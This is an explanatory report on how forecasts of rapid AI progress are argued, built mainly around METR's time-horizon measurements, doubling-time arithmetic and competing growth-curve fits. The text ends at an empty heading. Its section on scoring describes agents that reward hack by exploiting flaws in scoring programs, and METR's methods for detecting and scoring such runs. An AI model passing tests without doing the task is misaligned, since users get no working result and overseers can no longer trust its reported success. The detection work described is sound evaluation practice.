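# How Forecasts of Rapid AI Progress Are Argued and Tested

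## What a forecast of rapid AI progress claims and what can support it

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic claim about what AI systems will be able to do. Academics, forecasting platforms, AI companies and independent research groups all publish them, and over the past few years the forecast dates have moved closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, gives an example from Metaculus, a website that pools many forecasters' probability estimates. The median estimate on Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

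Some forecasters expect AI systems to improve rapidly over the next few years, and some of them expect the systems to end up doing most AI research themselves, as in the 2025 scenario AI 2027. These forecasters argue from measured trends, inputs such as computing power, expert judgement, qualitative reasoning and AI companies' reports about their own work. How well each of these supports a forecast depends on what the forecast is about.

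### Forecasts with different targets

The narrowest forecasts predict scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks researchers use to grade AI systems. A forecaster might claim that some system will score above 90% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by a given year. Anyone can settle that claim by looking up the score.

Task length is a more ambitious target. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length is the system's 50% time horizon, and a forecaster can predict the year in which it will reach a week or a month. Other forecasts concern milestones, which are levels of ability defined in words, such as the automation of AI research. AGI is the best-known milestone and the vaguest. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of it and related concepts. One requires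 systems that can do most economically valuable work, and another requires systems that match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A third entry, "transformative AI", often means a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

A forecast can depend more on how it defines its milestone than on what the forecaster knows about AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the economic deployment that full automation would require. Even when the definition stays the same, framing it differently moves the answers by ten to fifteen years.

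They also separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; companies put it into wide use; and its effects show up in productivity, employment or national security. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lag may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. The fourteen years between Metaculus's 2033 and the survey's 2047 are not all disagreement either, since the Metaculus question sets a lower bar. Common definitions would remove only some of the dispute, because people with similar training in the same organisation still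 reach very different dates from the same data.

Most of these dates are medians. If a forecaster's median for a milestone is 2033, she thinks there is a 50% chance it will arrive by then, and she may still consider both 2028 and 2050 plausible. The median of a group's answers is the middle one, and the others may be spread very widely around it.

Many forecasts are also conditional on a stated assumption. In a typical example, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) predicts that AI agents will be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend of the past six years continues for another two to four years. A reader can accept this forecast and still doubt that the trend will continue.

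### The three steps of a trend argument

The usual quantitative argument for rapid progress extrapolates a quantity that has grown steadily. The argument works only if researchers have measured the quantity well, its trend will continue, and a given value of it implies the forecast milestone. Different evidence bears on each of these conditions.

Measurement is mostly a matter for statisticians and people who build tests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and listed questions to check for any measure of this type. Do the tasks resemble real work? Can the results be explained by one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's ability? Does "human time" mean the same thing from task to task, and is it accurate? (For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timing and used an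 expert's estimate.) Are tasks that take people longer also harder for AI systems? Does the same increase in length bring the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale? Nguyen and Fithian tested only the last two questions and assumed that the answers to the earlier ones were yes.

On METR's software tasks, the time humans needed predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty did not rise evenly with time. Charts of AI progress generally use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 3 to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes the first step much easier than the second. A straight line therefore shows that the horizon has multiplied at a constant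 rate, but not necessarily that ability has grown evenly.

Measurements also have error bars. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. In a note on the limits of its own work, METR (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes the interval by redrawing its tasks at random many times and recalculating the horizon for each draw. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the suite, but not for the possibility that the whole suite differs from real work.

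A claim that a trend will continue can be judged by how long and how regularly the trend has run, what has driven it, and how earlier extrapolations turned out. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use systems' release dates to estimate their horizons, so the exponential growth in its chart is a finding rather than a product of the method. But a pattern in past data may not hold for the next data point, and extrapolation cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. Forecasters therefore look at the computing power and spending behind the trend, which they can partly project from hardware costs and investment plans.

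Expectations can keep a trend going. Moore's law began as an observation about the growth of computer chips, and the semiconductor industry then adopted it as a planning baseline. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts may work similarly, since optimistic ones attract money and talent.

Forecasts usually have the least data for the step from a number to a milestone. METR warns that a horizon of so many hours does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR's longer tasks are also self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve collaboration. Horizons vary by field too, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues, in discussing AGI,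 that the tasks come from software engineering, related fields and tests of reasoning, so a month-long horizon on them would not show that an AI system could do a month of anyone's job.

Evidence from actual work would help here. For instance, METR says that using a horizon to estimate how much AI speeds up research would require recording how long people spend prompting an AI system, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, which takes much richer data than a benchmark provides.

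### From a doubling time to a date

If a quantity doubles at a constant rate, its value after *t* months is the present value × 2^(*t* / doubling time). Setting that equal to the target and solving for *t* gives

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / present value)

where log₂ of a number is how many doublings it takes to get there from 1. Suppose the present horizon is 5 hours and the target is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The ratio is 32, which is five doublings. At seven months per doubling, close to METR's long-run estimate, the target is 35 months away. At four months, the faster pace that some forecasters read from recent data, it is 20 months away.

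Now suppose the 5 hours is wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

| Present horizon | Doublings to 160 hours | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 6 | 42 months | 24 months |
| 5 hours | 5 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 10 hours | 4 | 28 months | 16 months |

If a measurement is off by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, however far off the target is. METR said in 2025 that even a tenfold error in its measurements would shift arrival dates by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is about as wide, spanning three and a half doublings, or 14 months at the fast pace of four months per doubling and about two years at the slow pace of seven.

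An error in the doubling time matters more, because it is repeated with every doubling. The difference between a doubling time of four months and one of seven adds up to 15 months over five doublings and 30 over ten. So the robustness that METR claims applies to errors that change every measurement by the same factor, since these leave the slope unchanged. Errors that grow with task length do change the slope. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so systematically misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a fix that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling, but because the fix affected models unevenly, it also changed the slope.

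The target is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks automated research requires a horizon of a working year rather than a working month would add 3.6 doublings, or 14 to 25 months, to the forecast.

People inside AI companies also make this calculation. One frontier-lab researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) assumed a four-month doubling time "for my own planning purposes" and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away, which would take 20 months at that rate.

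The formula does not hold if the doubling time changes. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the five doublings in the example take 29 months instead of 35. Growth with a shrinking doubling time is called superexponential.

### Standards for judging the evidence

A forecast deserves more weight if it has a resolvable target, states its uncertainty, shows how far its date depends on its assumptions, has passed an out-of-sample test and rests on data that others can check. Current practice falls short on most of these criteria, and the RAND review is a convenient guide to the gaps. The review is best read as an overview of the field. It says that it is not a systematic review and that language models drafted most of the prose, which the researchers then checked, removing some invented citations.

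A target is resolvable if a rule stated in advance will settle whether the event has happened. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) adds that the observations leading up to the target must be comparable. That paper began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones but became an audit, because benchmark versions did not always keep the same scale, testing procedures changed, and few records linked a system's abilities to the resources behind it. To make a question about AGI checkable, a forecasting platform has to narrow the concept, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this narrowing makes platform dates earlier than survey dates.

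Forecasts that state probabilities can be scored once the outcomes are known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Over many questions, forecasters get a low average score by being both confident and well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. AGI is a single event that had not occurred when the RAND review appeared, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. The review proposes forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months ahead, but acknowledges that skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

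Some published forecast dates vary widely when one assumption changes. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a single parameter governs how quickly successive doublings become easier. According to METR, changing that parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Publishing such a range gives readers more information than publishing only its middle. Sarma and colleagues found that small teams or individuals build the influential models and that outsiders had rarely tested them this way. They reported that nobody had systematically reproduced the results or tried other assumptions.

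An out-of-sample test compares a prediction with data that was not used to make it. For example, Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted their curves on four groups and scored the predictions on the fifth, using the Brier score among other measures. This shows how well a curve predicts success on unfamiliar tasks. Testing a forecast of progress requires systems that did not exist when the forecaster made it, so the test has to wait until those systems are built.

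Nguyen and Fithian could do their work only because METR publishes its data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw results and the analysis code. But AI companies hold much of the evidence on whether AI systems are speeding up AI research, in commit logs and internal productivity figures that outsiders cannot inspect.

Data that can be checked can still come from too few sources. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal because surveys, prediction platforms and computing-based models all show it, but they rate specific predicted years as weak. They treat those methods as independent, yet warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* also found that repeated observations of AI progress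 depend heavily on a small number of sources. If survey respondents, platform users and modellers are all reacting to the same few charts, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests.

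## Trends in the length of tasks AI systems can complete

METR's plot of time horizons against release dates is the best known of the charts that forecasters share. The AI Futures Project has called the data behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites that endorsement as a sign of how easily flawed research persuades experts. Most of the disagreement is about particular steps in METR's procedure.

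### How METR computes a horizon

METR starts from a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks: 157 self-contained technical problems from HCAST, 66 very short tasks from SWAA, and 5 machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

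METR hires professionals to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and times them after asking them to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody has completed a task, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

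AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Each agent typically gets six to eight tries at a task, and a program marks each try as a pass or a failure.

Next, METR fits a curve for each model that converts the human time of a task into a probability of success. It uses a logistic curve, which has an S shape and falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

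p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. The fitting software chooses *h* and β so that the curve matches the model's passes and failures as closely as possible, with less weight per task for large families of similar tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β governs how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

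horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.6. Then 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of 5 hours, or 30 minutes. With a slope of 1, it would be a quarter of 5 hours, or 75 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 is close to the first of these cases. METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, only 27 minutes for 80% success. These estimates imply a slope of about 0.58. On this curve, the model fails about one in five tasks that take a person half an hour.

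In the last step, METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, using only models that led the field when they came out. If the base-2 logarithm rises by *b* a year, the doubling time is 1/*b* years. METR chose this exponential form because linear and hyperbolic curves fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much less well, though forecasters still dispute the trend's shape.

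### Results from March 2025 to May 2026

The March 2025 paper used about 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, METR projected that models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, one month of full-time work, in 2030. METR also noted at the time that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this was based on only six data points.

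In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a scoring program had errors. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
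| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
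| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth between the two columns, mainly because METR changed the tasks. Older models had shorter time horizons on the new suite and recent models had longer ones, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that Time Horizon 1.1 therefore measures a slightly different quantity. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR could not rerun the oldest models and kept their old values.

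METR also changed its evaluation software, which had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the previous software.

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a model that passes most of the suite, nearly all the data lie above the 50% line, and a flatter curve crosses that line at a longer task length. The penalty therefore tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. The January figures in the table still contain this error.

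The estimates for the strongest models are fragile even without a mistake. A logistic curve implies almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI agents occasionally fail these. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR measured this effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

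METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The method that best predicted results on held-out task families gave all models the same slope and implies a horizon of a little over eight hours for Opus 4.6.

A handful of tasks can change the result just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones.

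METR's chart showed Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein, a researcher at METR, stressed on Twitter how noisy the result was. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

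The time horizon would have to double 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours, METR's one-month mark. It would get there in early 2028 with a doubling time of 196 days, in mid-2027 with 131 days, and in January 2027 with 89 days. All three doubling times come from the same release of the data and differ only in the year from which METR starts the trend line. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours rather than 12, the date based on the 131-day doubling time would be five or six months later.

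METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the Time Horizon 1.1 task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems complete almost all of its tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### What a horizon does not mean

As METR explains in its note on limitations, a four-hour horizon means that a system can replace four hours of uninterrupted human labour with a 50% success rate. It does not mean that the system can work unattended for four hours. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

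The human in the comparison also knows little about the project, and METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on a piece of software for years may need 20 minutes for a change that takes a newcomer two hours, so an eight-hour horizon does not cover a day's work by an experienced employee.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when the model had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again therefore helps with only some failures. A user who learns which tasks belong to the reliable third can delegate them with much more confidence than a 50% success rate would justify.

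Doubling the horizon does not double the work that people can hand over. An AI system with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Very long horizons are also ambiguous. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR's suite cannot distinguish the two because it has no tasks with repeated human feedback.

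Marcus criticized the 50% threshold in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. He argued that unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI and that a graph of 50% success does not address it. He also noted that the supposedly exhausted task suite still has room to measure improvement at 80% or 95% success. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects similar growth at higher thresholds.

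That answer is weaker than it looks, because METR gets both the 50% and 80% horizons from one curve with two adjustable numbers. An improvement on hard tasks can change the curve's slope and lower the calculated 80% horizon, even if the model has become no worse on easy tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, a perfect system would score 98% and its calculated 99% horizon would be zero. Marcus is right that nobody has such data, and METR's expectation about high reliability is an extrapolation.

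### Whether the human times are right

Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times, in large part because timings take so much work to collect. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the incomplete set of timings for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially.

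METR compared its estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three. These errors do not simply cancel out, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, and those tasks determine the horizons of the strongest models.

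METR tested how errors in task lengths affect its time horizons in two ways. First, it capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Then it added artificial noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to noiseless data, which suggested a 25 to 40% lower horizon for Opus 4.6. METR warns against relying on the second estimate, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

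Leaving out failed human attempts biases the result in the opposite direction. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR excludes such attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger who had AI write nearly all the code, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. It also accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

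This supports METR's main defence, which is that the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even sizeable errors in individual times barely change the slope of the trend line. Errors that grow with task length could change the slope, and ErnestScribbler names one that cannot be tested with the public data. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR measured.

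Witkin objects that the people METR timed were a tiny and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes these contractors as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It acknowledges that they probably took longer than an expert would in a normal job, because they lacked context, and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

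Weak incentives would have a similar effect. METR asks people to work quickly, but a contractor with little to gain from speed may not, and the recorded times would then be too long. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about five months at four months per doubling. Weak incentives would distort the estimated growth rate only if they slowed people more on long tasks than on short ones, and the five timed tasks above eight hours are too few to check that.

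### Whether the tasks resemble work

Objections to the tasks themselves are stronger, and METR concedes much of their substance. Witkin takes several of them from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. No task requires the AI system to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few require it to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes.

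METR's experiments suggest that these differences matter. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite, and in later work they did substantially worse when METR judged their results as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Training makes the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, and any task that a program can grade is suitable. METR acknowledges that it can avoid overestimating real-world ability only if its tasks are more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard to achieve. Its note also cites a result from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid software jobs. The price of a job should roughly track the hours it takes an engineer, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. The METR researcher who wrote the note says he still does not know why.

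METR's positive argument is that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, although from very different levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The argument supports the growth rate but doesn't establish the level, and a forecast date depends on both. Someone predicting when AI systems could do a month of research has to know their current horizon on research tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, far short of a month. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports rising success on such tasks.

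A constant hundredfold gap between benchmark tasks and real work would delay a forecast by 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years if each doubling takes four months. If the gap is widening, as Naam believes, no fixed delay will correct for it.

### How scoring treats cheating

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the record of each run for it, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the tasks it altered or removed included some that were easy to cheat on.

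A run in which the model cheats scores zero, which is reasonable because a user who asked for working software did not get it. But *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* raises the possibility that models sometimes cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly. In those cases, the score would understate the model's ability.

The rule for counting cheating can change the measured horizon a good deal, even when the agent's behaviour is the same. Suppose that on five-hour tasks an agent passes honestly in 50% of its runs, cheats in 20% and fails in 30%. With cheating counted as failure, the horizon is five hours. If METR dropped the cheating runs, the success rate would be 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and on a curve with a slope of 0.6 the horizon would be nearly 12 hours. If METR counted them as passes, the rate would be 70% and the horizon more than 20 hours.

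A constant rate of cheating would not change the doubling time. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, METR's rule understates growth in ability, and if they cheat less often, part of the measured growth comes from better behaviour. That part is real progress in a forecast of useful work, but it distorts a forecast of what systems could do if they tried.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),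 a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. The details call for some caution because the summary is second-hand and gives the doubling time of the original plot as four months, when it was seven.

Longer and more expensive tasks let METR extend the top of its scale, but they also make it harder to measure how long the tasks take humans. Timing even one specialist on a task that takes weeks is expensive. The more METR relies on estimates instead, the more the upper end of the trend depends on how well experts can guess the length of tasks that nobody has done.

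The judgement tasks are more directly relevant to forecasts that AI systems will take over AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports, however, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a design can clear METR's bar without being one that its staff would use.

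Two verbal grades given a year apart can show whether performance rose or fell, but not how quickly. To extend a trend as it does for software, METR would need a scale on which equal steps represent comparable gains. The time a human needs to complete a task is a poor measure when the quality of the result matters more than finishing.

There is also reason to expect slower progress on such tasks. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the gain in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to appear, as when choosing a research direction. For anyone who uses METR's trend to predict when research will be automated, the central open question is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to hard-to-verify ones. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify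 tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

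## Whether the data can tell one growth curve from another

METR assumes exponential growth when it fits a straight trend line on a logarithmic chart, but two other shapes are plausible. Superexponential growth would bend the line upwards. An S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, begins exponentially, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its growth in absolute terms is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

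### Three curves through the same points

Far below its ceiling, an S-curve is almost exactly exponential. A superexponential curve also looks nearly straight on a logarithmic chart if its doubling time shrinks slowly. As an invented example, take three formulas for the horizon in minutes after *t* years:

- exponential: h = 4 × 2^(2t)
- superexponential: h = 2^(2.2 + 1.4t + 0.2t²)
- S-shaped: h = 1000 / (1 + 277 × e^(−1.45t))

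Suppose researchers have measured models from year 0 to year 3.

| Year | Exponential | Superexponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 min | 4.6 min | 3.6 min |
| 1 | 16 min | 14 min | 15 min |
| 2 | 64 min | 56 min | 62 min |
| 3 | 256 min | 294 min | 219 min |
| 4 | 17 hours | 34 hours | 9 hours |
| 5 | 68 hours | 314 hours | 14 hours |

Up to year 3, the superexponential curve and the S-curve stay within 15% of the exponential curve, while METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. Yet by then the superexponential curve's doubling time has already fallen from nearly nine months to under five. The S-curve reaches its inflection point at about year 3.9, after the data end. By year 5, the highest forecast is more than 20 times the lowest.

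Errors at the top of the scale can also look like a bend in the growth curve. METR's tentative correction for noise in task lengths lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 0.4 to 0.7 of a doubling, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The reduction for Opus 4.6 is larger than the 0.2 of a doubling that separates the superexponential curve from the exponential one in year 3 of the example.

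### The case for an S-curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data do not support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's published horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had considered an S-curve in its own 2025 paper and reported an inflection far in the future.

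The result depends on how the fit weights errors. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. Overshooting a 150-minute horizon by 20% then adds 900 to the total squared error, while overshooting a 4-minute horizon by a factor of two adds only 16. The most recent models therefore determine the fit, and their horizons, measured in minutes, had risen almost in a straight line.

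On that measure, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential had one of 340, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. METR's interval for GPT-5 on the same tasks runs from 68 to 281 minutes, so the 13-minute improvement is far smaller than the measurement error. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, compared with two for the exponential, and METR did not choose its curve to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and uses only data the curves had already been fitted to. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are.

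Their more interesting proposal explains why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. They model a system's horizon as the base model's ability multiplied by the gain from training it to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They also prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly staggered inflection points keeps growing until the last inflection and then levels off. If they are right, anyone who extends METR's trend line is assuming that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving.

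The theorem fits the recent data less well than the general idea does. In the theorem, growth slows each time one component flattens, but METR's measured doubling time has shortened since 2024. A newly added ability would have to improve unusually steeply to cause that shortening.

Models released since then contradict the simple S-curve. Its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, and METR put o3 (April 2025) at 94 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 138, so the ceiling must be roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the fit, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on METR's newer suite. GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on that suite, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at five to seven hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to 5 hours, so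 this model alone does not rule out such a ceiling. But Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of about 4 hours even at 80% success, and its 50% horizon must be longer. An S-curve with a later inflection would still fit the data.

The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026. Both forecasts were too low for early 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives less than four hours by February. If Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update is right, exponential progress on checkable tasks continued, which counts against a levelling-off in mid-2026.

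### Estimating tasks, models and trend together

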